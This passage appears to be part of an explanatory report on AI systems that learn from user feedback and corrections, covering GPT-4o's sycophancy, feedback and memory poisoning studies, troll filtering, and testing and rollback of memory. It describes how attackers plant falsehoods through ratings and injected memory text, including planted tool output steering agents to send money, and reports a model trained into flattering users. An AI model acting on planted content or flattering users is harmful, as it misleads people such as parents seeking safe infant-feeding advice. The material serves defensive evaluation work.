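Training the chatbot to imitate its users would have been worse. Crowdworkers judged 66.3% of users' messages good, compared with 83.1% of the chatbot's. When Xu and colleagues added all the users' messages to the smaller model's training, the reward model's score for its replies fell from 83.3% to 79.0%.

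Better ratings also didn't make the smaller model safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after training on the reward model's ratings. The researchers raised it to 99.6% by training the model specifically to decline unsafe subjects but not safe ones. A model can therefore get a high overall rating and still have a problem that affects a small share of conversations.

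The biggest limitation for a correctable question-answering system is that the crowdworkers judged whether a reply was good rather than whether it was true, so they could approve a false answer about honey if it was clear, relevant and pleasant to read.

### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within a day, Tay was posting racist messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company suspended the experiment and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets.

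However, Tay may not be a good example of harmful retraining. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users produced some of the offensive posts by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Tay composed others itself, but Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw, so it is unclear how much users changed what Tay had learned.

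OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is a clearer case, and it did not involve an attack. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company trains its models with several reward signals, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

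A weighted sum shows how this could happen. If *m* is a reply's score on the main signal and *u* its score from users' ratings, the total reward is

$$R = w_m m + w_u u$$

Suppose a parent writes that they trust their instincts and are going to give the baby honey. An honest warning scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a reply that praises the parent's instincts scores 0.6 and 0.95. These numbers are invented. The warning scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.67, if the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, but the praise scores higher, about 0.78 to 0.70, if the weights are equal. Training with equal weights would teach the model to flatter users even if every rating were sincere.

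OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the positive signals. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

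That might reduce flattery, since people may eventually tire of it. It would help less with a belief that users never discover is false. A parent who follows advice to give a baby honey and sees no ill effects could remain satisfied with the advice for years.

### Why a bad lesson is hard to find and remove

An operator can find and delete a false memory entry, but can't look up which ratings influenced a retrained model's answer. Training combines the effects of all the ratings in the same weights, which the model uses for every answer.

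The arithmetic of training explains why the operator can't simply subtract a bad rating. Training changes the weights in many small steps. In simplified form, after *T* steps they are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the starting weights, η sets the size of each step, and *g<sub>t</sub>* is the direction calculated from the examples in step *t*. Each direction depends on the weights left by the previous steps. If a bad rating affected step 10, it also slightly changed step 11 and everything after it. Subtracting the original change would leave those later effects in place.

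Deleting the rating from the database does not change a model that has already learned from it. To remove the rating's influence completely, the developer has to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on the rating and repeat the training without it. If the developer also trained a reward model on the rating, they have to retrain that first. BlenderBot 3x, the retrained version of BlenderBot 3, went through three rounds of training, so an error in the first could have affected the next two.

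It may also be unclear what to remove. OpenAI knew within days that GPT-4o had become too agreeable, but its explanation a week later was still tentative because several changes might have contributed. It restored the entire previous version, which took about 24 hours, instead of removing only the effect of the ratings, so users presumably also lost whatever the update had improved. OpenAI made a faster fix on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives as text.

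Developers can make removal easier by keeping what the system learns from feedback in a separate component. FeedbackQA's reranker had its own weights, so an operator could switch it off and still have the original system. Developers can also train a small set of added weights for each batch of feedback. Removing those weights would undo everything learned from the batch, including the good lessons, but would not require retraining the rest of the model. Removing a batch becomes harder once later batches build on it.

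The developer could also try to overwrite the bad answer by editing the weights, but as with other edits, the new answer might not carry over to rephrased questions.

### Planting a falsehood through ratings

Poisoning a model through its feedback buttons seems harder than poisoning a correction memory, because the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating but the model writes the reply. The baby-food company can type "pasteurised honey is safe from birth" into a correction memory, but it can't insert that sentence into the training data as easily.

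In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that this obstacle is weaker than it looks. Their simulated attacker used prompts that sometimes made the model produce the desired falsehood, then rated those replies positively. One falsehood was about an invented animal called a wag, which supposedly lived in the African jungle. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

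They then asked the model to choose between a statement that treated the wag as real and one that did not. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the change.

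Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the falsehood half the time. At 51%, the model had lost its preference for the true statement but had gained little preference for the false one. Even 65% is a fairly mild preference. When the researchers bypassed the feedback buttons and put the poisoned examples directly into the training data, the rate reached 97%.

The results also depended heavily on what the attacker planted and how the researchers tested for it. The open-ended tests in the table asked questions such as "What is a wag?" without offering answer options.

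| What the attacker planted | Poisoned examples | Chosen from two options | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal, with another training method (DPO) | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

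With up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, the model still gave its original kind of answer to open-ended questions about the invented animals and the false news. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Most people ask a chatbot open-ended questions, so these results are probably a better guide to the danger than the two-option tests.

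The insecure code was much easier to plant. It left out a standard security check on web connections, and the model already knew how to write code that way. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier for ratings to strengthen a behaviour the model has already learned than to replace its knowledge with something new. If so, common misconceptions may be easier to plant than invented facts. A model that already gives some probability to "pasteurised honey is safe for babies" might need little feedback to start asserting it, though the researchers didn't test this.

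The training method mattered too. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from individual replies marked good or bad. DPO learns from pairs in which one reply is marked better than the other. Both measure how far training has moved the model with the log ratio

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{\text{probability of reply } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ after training}}{\text{probability before training}}$$

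If a reply's probability rises from 5% to 20%, *r* is ln 4, or about 1.4. KTO raises *r* for replies with good ratings and lowers it for those with bad ones, while DPO widens the gap in *r* between the two replies in a pair. Hillel and colleagues describe the effects of the two methods as comparable, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51%. The DPO result suggests that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, but also that a developer's choice of method can greatly reduce the harm.

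The researchers retrained only two open models, each with about 7 billion weights. They also tried the attacker's prompts on GPT-5, a commercial model, which produced the planted statement 43% of the time. They did not test whether rating those replies would change a commercial system. Companies may filter their feedback, limit how much they use from each person, or train a reward model first. A reward model might reduce the effect of a small group of strange ratings, or it might learn a false pattern from them and apply it to other replies. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

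### Why more honest feedback may not help

Hillel and colleagues found that a large service is not necessarily safe just because honest users outnumber attackers. In the two-option test with false financial news, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with about 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the total.

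Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects. If *N<sub>p</sub>* and *N<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *g<sub>p</sub>* and *g<sub>c</sub>* are how far an average example of each kind moves the model toward the false claim, the total push is roughly

$$N_p\, g_p + N_c\, g_c$$

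Ten thousand ratings of recipes and travel advice have a *g<sub>c</sub>* near zero for a claim about the stock market, so they can't offset the poisoned ratings. Honest ratings of replies about the stock market could cancel the poisoned ones, because they would push the model in the opposite direction. Similarly, in some of the attacks on shared memories, adding honest entries helped only if they competed with the planted ones.

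Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which found the same pattern for malicious examples in training data. If this holds for feedback, a service with ten million ratings would need much the same protection as one with ten thousand. A percentage limit would be a poor safeguard, because 0.1% of ten million ratings is 10,000.

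The 73% comes from a two-option test in which the untrained model already chose the falsehood 34% of the time, and the open-ended answers were far harder to change. This evidence therefore doesn't mean that a hundred ratings could change whatever a commercial model tells its users.

### Scoring users by their other ratings

A developer can try to remove bad feedback before training. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test in which a small model learned to classify messages as safe or unsafe from simulated users' labels. Some users were honest "helpers", and others were "trolls" who mislabelled messages in various ways.

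When every user was a helper, the trained model's error rate was 4%. When half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, it rose to 31%. Removing every mislabelled example brought it down to 8%, but this is possible only in a test where the researchers know who the trolls are.

Most of the practical methods began by dividing the data into several parts. For each part, the researchers trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They could then remove each example whose label disagreed with the prediction, or remove all the examples from any user whose labels disagreed too often. Used alone, removing individual examples gave an error rate of 19%, and removing whole users gave 23%, partly because it threw away the trolls' correct labels. The best method removed the worst users and then the remaining suspicious examples, which cut the error rate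 to 12%.

When all the users were helpers, the filter removed some good examples and raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that combines an example's own score with the user's record:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the user's other examples})$$

Here *f* is the probability that the model gives the user's label, and *g* is the average of *f* over everything else the user submitted. The number α sets the weight of *f* relative to *g*. The system removes examples that score below a threshold.

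The same formula can illustrate how a filter might treat statements that users have marked as true. In this example, α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and the other numbers are invented:

| User and statement | Example's own score | User's record | Combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent: honey can cause botulism in babies | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Kept |
| Grandparent: pasteurised honey is safe from birth | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | Kept |
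| Company: pasteurised honey is safe from birth | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Removed |

The filter keeps the parent's true statement, which contradicts what the model believes, only because the parent has been reliable before. This is an advantage over checking each example separately, which would remove the statement. But the filter also keeps the grandparent's false statement for the same reason, and gives it a higher score. The filter measures whether a person usually agrees with the model, which is only indirect evidence that a particular claim is true. The company could also build a good record by rating a few dozen easy answers honestly before mentioning honey.

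In the printed formula, setting α to 1 ignores the user's record, and setting it to 0 ignores the example. Ju and colleagues later remark that α = 0 gives the method that judges each example alone, which contradicts the formula. Shuster and colleagues instead describe the score as the example's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores, and the remark would be correct for that version. Anyone implementing the method should check which version they are using.

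All these filters failed against what the researchers call *gaslight trolls*, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and always mark them as safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% with these users. One example-based method also had an error rate of 21%, and the others did worse, at between 28% and 38%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these messages, so the model had no way to learn that the labels were wrong.

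This is discouraging for a correctable system because the company behaves similarly, submitting plausible falsehoods on a subject the model knows little about and marking them all as true. A score based on the model's own predictions is least useful on the subjects where the model most needs correction. The system would need outside evidence, such as official feeding guidance or labels from a qualified reviewer.

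### Filtering feedback from a real chatbot

Xu and colleagues applied these methods to BlenderBot 3's public feedback. Filtering out unreliable users raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, a much smaller improvement than in SafetyMix. The feedback probably had fewer errors to remove, since real users don't reverse most of their ratings.

Bad behaviour in conversation was also a poor predictor of bad ratings. In more than a quarter of the conversations, a safety classifier flagged over 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers still approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked in these conversations, compared with 91.7% in the others. Many people who insult a chatbot apparently still rate it fairly honestly. Discarding all their feedback would lose some useful ratings, including ratings of how the chatbot responds to insults.

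As a precaution, the researchers built the final version without positive examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe ones. They didn't measure how much this contributed to the final 94.4%.

The mix of users can also change quickly. Before BlenderBot 3's main launch, a small advertising campaign brought in people who were much less hostile than later users. After news coverage and social media posts, many more users discussed divisive politics or Meta itself. A filter tuned on the early users might have seemed adequate until the main launch.

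### When consistent trolls are useful

Removing a troll's labels wastes information if the troll is predictable. Someone who reverses every answer on a true-or-false exam reveals all the correct answers to anyone who knows the answers are reversed. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) used this idea to recover correct labels even when most users were trolls.

The method needs several people to label the same messages. In the experiments, each of 200 messages received labels from 5 of 50 simulated users. A statistical model then sorted the messages into two groups and estimated how each user tended to label each group. It didn't use the messages' text, so it took little compute to run.

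A troll who reverses most of their labels is much more informative than a careless user, once the system has estimated how often they do it. Suppose the troll reverses 95% of their labels, calling unsafe messages safe 95% of the time and safe messages safe only 5% of the time. Their label "safe" then multiplies the odds that the message is unsafe by 19. A careless user who picks 95% of their labels by tossing a coin, and labels the rest correctly, is right 52.5% of the time. Their label "safe" multiplies the odds that the message is safe by only 0.525/0.475, or about 1.1.

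The simulations supported this. When 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method was highly accurate and always beat a majority vote. When the same share of users chose 95% of their labels at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

The statistical model separates the messages into two groups but doesn't identify which group is safe. Ilagan assumed the larger group was safe, which was true of the data. A similar assumption would be reasonable for a correctable system's premises if most were known to be true, but not for a collection of disputed premises, where half or more may be false. A small set of statements that experts have already checked would be a better way to identify the groups.

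An attacker can also lie selectively. The company could rate everything except honey honestly, and the method would classify it as a reliable user. The experiments don't cover this case, because the simulated trolls had no particular claim to promote. They also don't compare the method directly with the filters from SafetyMix. Each user had to label about 20 messages, roughly five times as many as those filters would have required, so a developer might have to pay people to do it.

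### Using ratings without trusting each one

Instead of training directly on what users say, a developer can use ratings to find answers that need attention, then have a qualified person check those answers and write the training examples. If many parents dislike an answer about honey, a reviewer can look up the official guidance. A false rating would then waste some of the reviewer's time but wouldn't teach the model a falsehood unless the reviewer also made a mistake.

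This is slower and more expensive than training on every rating, but the BlenderBot 3x results suggest that a fairly small number of careful annotations can be more useful than a large number of free ones. Reviewing only disliked answers would still miss false answers that users like. The developer should also send reviewers a random sample of answers, plus extra answers on subjects such as infant feeding, where a mistake could hurt someone.

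If the developer trains on users' ratings, limiting the number of ratings from each account on a subject is more useful than limiting the share of suspicious feedback. Suppose an attack needs 200 ratings on one subject. With a limit of five per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts instead of one. A determined attacker could still create them, but the attack would be easier to notice. The limit would have little effect on most honest users, who seldom rate more than a few answers about the same subject.

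The developer can also choose which lessons to train into the weights. Staying on topic and asking what "last year" means are general skills that no single memory entry can teach. A disputed claim about honey fits in one sentence, which the system can keep in memory with its source and date. Once reviewers have settled the claim, the developer can add it to the training data and keep the memory entry as a backup.

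## Testing whether the gains outweigh the risks

A single accuracy score isn't enough to decide whether to release a correctable system, because average accuracy can rise while the system gives a few hundred parents dangerous advice about giving honey to infants. The person approving the release needs to know what users' corrections improve, what they make worse, and how quickly the operator can remove a bad one.

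Every test should use the same version of the system with the same settings. Dash and colleagues conclude that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. A developer who measured the gains with permissive memory settings and the safety with strict ones could report good results for both, even if no single system achieves both.

### Seven quantities and the test sets they need

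| Quantity | Test set |
|---|---|
| Gain on unseen questions | New questions that depend on the corrected facts |
| Right answers turned wrong | Questions the system answers correctly without memory, some similar to a correction and some unrelated |
| True corrections refused | Corrections that experts have confirmed, about premises the model gets wrong |
| False corrections accepted | Plausible false statements about premises the model gets right, including honest mistakes |
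| Effect on other users | Questions from people who didn't make the correction, with and without it in the shared store |
| Attack success | Attacks by testers who know the defences and can revise their attempts |
| Time to find and undo a bad entry | Entries that testers plant without warning the staff, plus anything the system derives from them |

The tester can measure the first two quantities together by asking each question with and without memory. If *b* of *n* answers become right with memory and *c* become wrong, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of roughly √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers become right and 40 become wrong. The gain is 2 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is also about 2 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The tester should also run the questions twice without memory to measure how many answers change by chance.

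The true and false corrections should cover the same subjects and sound equally well informed. Otherwise, a filter could score well just by rejecting clumsy sentences. The parent's statement about botulism and the company's statement about pasteurised honey would make a good pair.

Detecting rare failures requires large test sets. If the system refuses all 300 false corrections in a test, its true acceptance rate could still be about 1%. A service that receives 1,000 similar false corrections a day might then accept ten of them.

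*Memoir* (2026) tests what checks contribute by comparing three versions of a system that remembers false alarms from software security scanners: one with a fixed memory, one that updates its memory from feedback without checks, and one that updates it with checks. All three start with the same entries and receive the same feedback in the same order, and the test cases are not used to build the memory or tune the checks. A tester adapting this design to a correctable system should add a version with no memory. The results would then show both the harm the checks prevent and the benefit they block.

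The tester should repeat the measurements as the memory grows. TeachMe's accuracy didn't improve when Dalvi Mishra and colleagues increased the share of training questions it had seen from 20% to 30%. They warn that a larger memory can supply more distracting facts.

### How many malicious sessions would cancel the gain

Suppose an honest teaching session adds *g* percentage points of accuracy and a malicious one removes *d*. If a share *m* of sessions is malicious, the average change is

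$$(1-m)\,g - m\,d$$

This is zero when

$$m = \frac{g}{g+d}$$

TeachMe's trial with real users gives a rough value for *g*. Corrections repaired 41 of 208 answers and spoiled 7, a net gain of about 16 points. The trial had no malicious users, so it gives no value for *d*. But TeachMe started with 38% of its answers right, so a malicious session could remove at most 38 points. In that worst case, the gain disappears when 16/54, or about 30%, of sessions are malicious.

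This is only an illustration. 30% would be a poor safety limit on the share of malicious sessions, because a newer system would have less to gain and more to lose. Suppose the system starts at 95% and gains 2 points from an honest session. If a malicious session removes 10 points, the limit is 2/12, or about 17%. If it removes all 95, the limit is 2/97, or about 2%.

The calculation also gives every answer equal weight. If a spoiled answer does nine times as much harm as a repaired one does good, *d* must be multiplied by nine, and the limit in the TeachMe example falls from 30% to about 4.5%.

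### Why a shared store changes the calculation

The break-even formula assumes that each session affects only one person's answers. In a shared store, a single malicious session can affect everyone, so the share of malicious sessions says little about the harm. The number of people who receive a wrong answer depends on how often the system uses the entry and how long it stays in place:

$$\text{wrong answers} = \text{questions per day} \times \text{share that retrieve the entry} \times \text{share of those spoiled} \times \text{days}$$

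Suppose a service answers a million questions a day. It retrieves the company's entry for 0.1% of them, the entry spoils 30% of those answers, and the operator removes it after seven days. The total is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.30 \times 7 = 2{,}100$$

These inputs are also invented. The 2,100 wrong answers are only 0.03% of the week's seven million, so overall accuracy would barely change.

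By the same arithmetic, a true entry that the system retrieves equally often, and that repairs 30% of those answers, would fix about 110,000 answers in a year. This is a strong argument for sharing corrections if most are true and the operator finds the false ones quickly. But unlike an honest user, who corrects whatever they happened to ask about, an attacker can choose a popular or dangerous subject.

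The operator has the most direct control over how many days the entry remains. Removing it after one day would reduce the wrong answers from 2,100 to 300, the same reduction as making the attack one-seventh as effective.

### MemoryDojo and poisoning through memory

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how far one piece of planted text can influence an agent's later work. Its 155 task sequences covered office work, travel, banking and Slack. In the main tests, the attacker's text appeared once, in a tool's output during the first task. The agent then did ordinary tasks in new sessions, where the text could affect it only through memory. The attacker's goals included getting the agent to send $10 to a certain account and to recommend a certain hotel.

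The researchers tried both plain attack text and text that another model had improved over several rounds of practice. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences that stayed within one area:

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the improved text | Later tasks that served the attacker, plain text | Later tasks that served the attacker, improved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
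| Graphiti | 30.6% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 92.8% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Letta would have looked fairly safe against Memora in a test with only plain text, but it did worst against the improved text. The amount already in memory also mattered. On sequences that mixed all four areas, Letta again had the highest attack rate, 14.3% of later tasks, when its memory started empty, but the rate was zero when it started with about 50 earlier conversations. A tester should therefore fill the memory realistically before attacking it.

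The same attack can look minor or serious depending on whether results are counted by task or by sequence. With the earlier conversations in memory, Memora served the attacker in 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.2% of sequences.

The planted content also spread. With the improved text, 37% to 63% of later sessions that retrieved planted content, depending on the memory system, retrieved at least one entry created or altered after the original attack. Deleting the original entry would have left those entries in place.

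Yang and colleagues measured whether agents completed their legitimate tasks, but not how much memory helped compared with having none. Their benchmark also doesn't test whether agents wrongly refuse honest corrections, whether a bad entry affects other users, or whether bad entries can be found and removed. Its attacks arrive through tools and are mostly designed to make the agent take an action, so the results only partly indicate how agents would handle false factual corrections from users.

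### MemoryBench and learning from feedback

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory systems learn from users' feedback. It drew on 11 public datasets, using four-fifths of the sampled cases to generate feedback and the rest to test the systems. A language model played the user on open-ended tasks, while on others the feedback came from simple templates based on the known answer.

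The table shows scores with Qwen3-8B on a scale from 0 to 1. "Simple search" stores the text and retrieves similar passages. Its row gives the best score among four versions in each subject, which makes it look a little better than any single version would.

| System | Open-domain | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.652 | 0.715 | 0.464 |
| Best simple search | 0.658 | 0.719 | 0.501 |
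| A-Mem | 0.624 | 0.711 | 0.468 |
| Mem0 | Too slow to test | 0.697 | 0.445 |
| MemoryOS | 0.589 | 0.621 | 0.429 |

Ai and colleagues write that systems with memory mostly beat the plain model, but they did so in only 6 of 20 comparisons of these subject scores. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the best simple search gained 0.027 on open-domain tasks, 0.009 on academic ones and 0.032 on legal ones.

Seeing the feedback raised the model's score on most datasets when it retried the same question. The systems were much worse at applying old feedback to new questions, so a demonstration in which a user corrects an answer and asks again is a poor measure of the gain on unseen questions.

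MemoryBench reports average scores, which hide how many right answers became wrong. Its simulated users have the correct answer or the grading criteria, so its main results don't show what happens when users are mistaken or dishonest. It also doesn't test the removal of bad entries or effects on other users.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) adds wrong feedback to a similar test. It reversed 10% or 20% of the right-or-wrong ratings that a memory system called DeMem learned from, but scored the final answers correctly. Performance fell gradually, and with 10% reversed, DeMem still beat the best competing memory system. But the reversals were random, and an attacker would concentrate them on one subject, where they could do much more damage with little effect on the average.

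### Measuring benefit and poisoning on the same system

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, come closest to measuring the gains and risks together. They compared several memory systems on eight benchmarks but tested only their own prototype, MilaMem, on an adapted version of MPBench. MilaMem answered 73.2% of questions about long past conversations correctly, compared with 6.8% for the same agent without memory. When they planted bad entries directly in its memory, its answers followed them in 60% of 360 attacks. Screening entries before storage and after retrieval reduced this to 11.4%.

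However, they measured accuracy with the screening turned off, so the results don't show whether MilaMem could achieve 73.2% and 11.4% at once. A separate test suggests that screening also loses facts that should be kept. When a filter enforced users' rules about what to store, MilaMem lost 15.5% of the facts those rules allowed. The filter against poisoning had different instructions, so its losses could be higher or lower.

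The results for edits are more worrying for a correctable system. When users asked the agent to change a stored fact, no memory system succeeded on more than 3.7% of requests. The test was strict, since the agent had to have known the old fact and then give only the updated answer when asked about other facts that depended on it. But users expect a correction to carry over to those other facts. Deletion worked better, with MilaMem carrying out 47% of requests. Goel and colleagues caution that they used each system through a common interface, which may leave out some of the systems' own editing features.

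In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed bad memory entries through to their removal. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. They then gave each poisoned agent a clean-up request that did not identify the bad entry.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but kept all the good entries in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, ranging from 21% to 93% across individual combinations. Checking only whether the bad entry was gone would have greatly overstated how well the clean-up worked.

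| Quantity | MemoryDojo | MemoryBench | HEAMS | MemSecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on unseen questions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right answers turned wrong | Partly | No | No | No |
| True corrections refused | No | No | Partly | No |
| False corrections accepted | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Effect on other users | No | No | No | No |
| Attack success | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to find and undo | No | No | Success only | Success only |

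The four tests don't cover effects on other users, so a system with a shared store also needs the paired test from *No Attacker Needed*. The developer would have to measure the clean-up time separately.

### Watching the system after release

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no long-term case study of such a system in real use. Advice on monitoring therefore rests mostly on reasoning and short experiments.

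An easy first step is to ask the deployed system a fixed set of questions every day and compare its answers with known ones. The set should include dangerous subjects and questions close to past corrections, such as whether a six-year-old can take honey for a cough. Several wordings of each question would help, because a stored correction may affect only some of them. The system shouldn't save these exchanges, or the test would gradually change the memory it is testing. The operator should also keep the questions secret so that an attacker can't avoid them.

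Fixed questions won't catch an error on a subject nobody thought to include. For those, the operator can take a random sample of the day's real questions and answer each one again with memory off. If the answer changes, and rerunning the question shows that the change wasn't chance, a reviewer looks at both versions. In the example above, the company's entry spoils 0.03% of all answers. The chance that a sample of *k* questions contains at least one of them is

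$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^k$$

With 1,000 questions a day, this is about 26% on the first day and 88% by the end of the week. With 10,000, it is about 95% on the first day. If memory changes 2% of answers at that volume, reviewers would have 200 pairs to read each day, which seems manageable for such a service. They also have to recognise the wrong answer, so health questions should go to someone qualified.

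The log of entries retrieved for each answer should also record the model and memory versions. When a reviewer finds a bad answer, they can remove the retrieved entries one at a time and ask the question again to find which one caused it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording what prompted a deletion, the evidence against the entry, the later claims and actions the entry affected, and the steps taken to recover.

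### Rehearsing a rollback

The operator should practise removing a bad entry before a real attack. Engineers who run other computer systems often set a *recovery-time objective*, the longest acceptable time to restore service, and a *recovery-point objective*, the largest acceptable loss of recent data, measured in time. *Always-On Agents* found that nobody had quantified either for agent memory. For the honey service, the operator might aim to correct dangerous advice within a day and lose no more than an hour of honest corrections.

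In a rehearsal, testers plant a false entry in a copy of the live system and leave it long enough for the system to build summaries from it. They record when staff notice the entry, when staff remove it, and when the system's answers are correct again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that a rollback cover summaries, search indexes, saved plans and anything else derived from the bad entry, and that the operator state which of these they repaired and tested.

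The final questions matter because parts of a deleted statement can remain in memory. In one experiment in *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), models reconstructed a deleted item exactly from separately stored parts in 61.5% to 99.0% of cases, even though no complete copy remained in memory. Deleting everything that the records linked to the item reduced the rate to zero. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a study in which none of five memory systems enforced every withdrawal. Two could return a withdrawn entry alongside its replacement, and ranked the withdrawn entry first.

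*memorywire* (2026) reports on a recovery test with a score that could also suit a rehearsal. If *E* measures how completely the procedure removes bad entries, *U* how much useful memory it keeps, and *R* how well it prevents the bad content from returning, the score is

$$\frac{2EU}{E+U} \times R$$

A procedure that deletes nothing scores zero, as does one that deletes everything. A procedure that scores 0.9 for removal, 0.6 for keeping useful memory and 0.8 for preventing a return gets a total of about 0.58. The best of the seven procedures tested scored 0.64 by deleting entries from untrusted sources. Another, which searched for hidden commands and for leaked secrets, scored 0.036 on the plausible false statements used in the test. Deleting by source would be harder in a system that users can correct, because good and bad corrections both come from users. The operator would need to trace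 corrections to individual accounts.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that when an attack targeted the backups, they survived only if the compromised agent couldn't reach them. With backups protected this way, the system recovered from all eight attacks tested. But each successful restoration in the main tests also erased the one legitimate update the researchers had made since the backup, so the operator should keep a separate record of legitimate corrections and reapply them after restoring a backup.

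The exposure calculation uses the number of days measured in the rehearsal. If the staff need three days to restore the right answers, the company's entry would produce 900 wrong ones. The person approving the system may accept that for shop opening hours but not for infant feeding. They could keep corrections about infant feeding private until the staff can respond faster.
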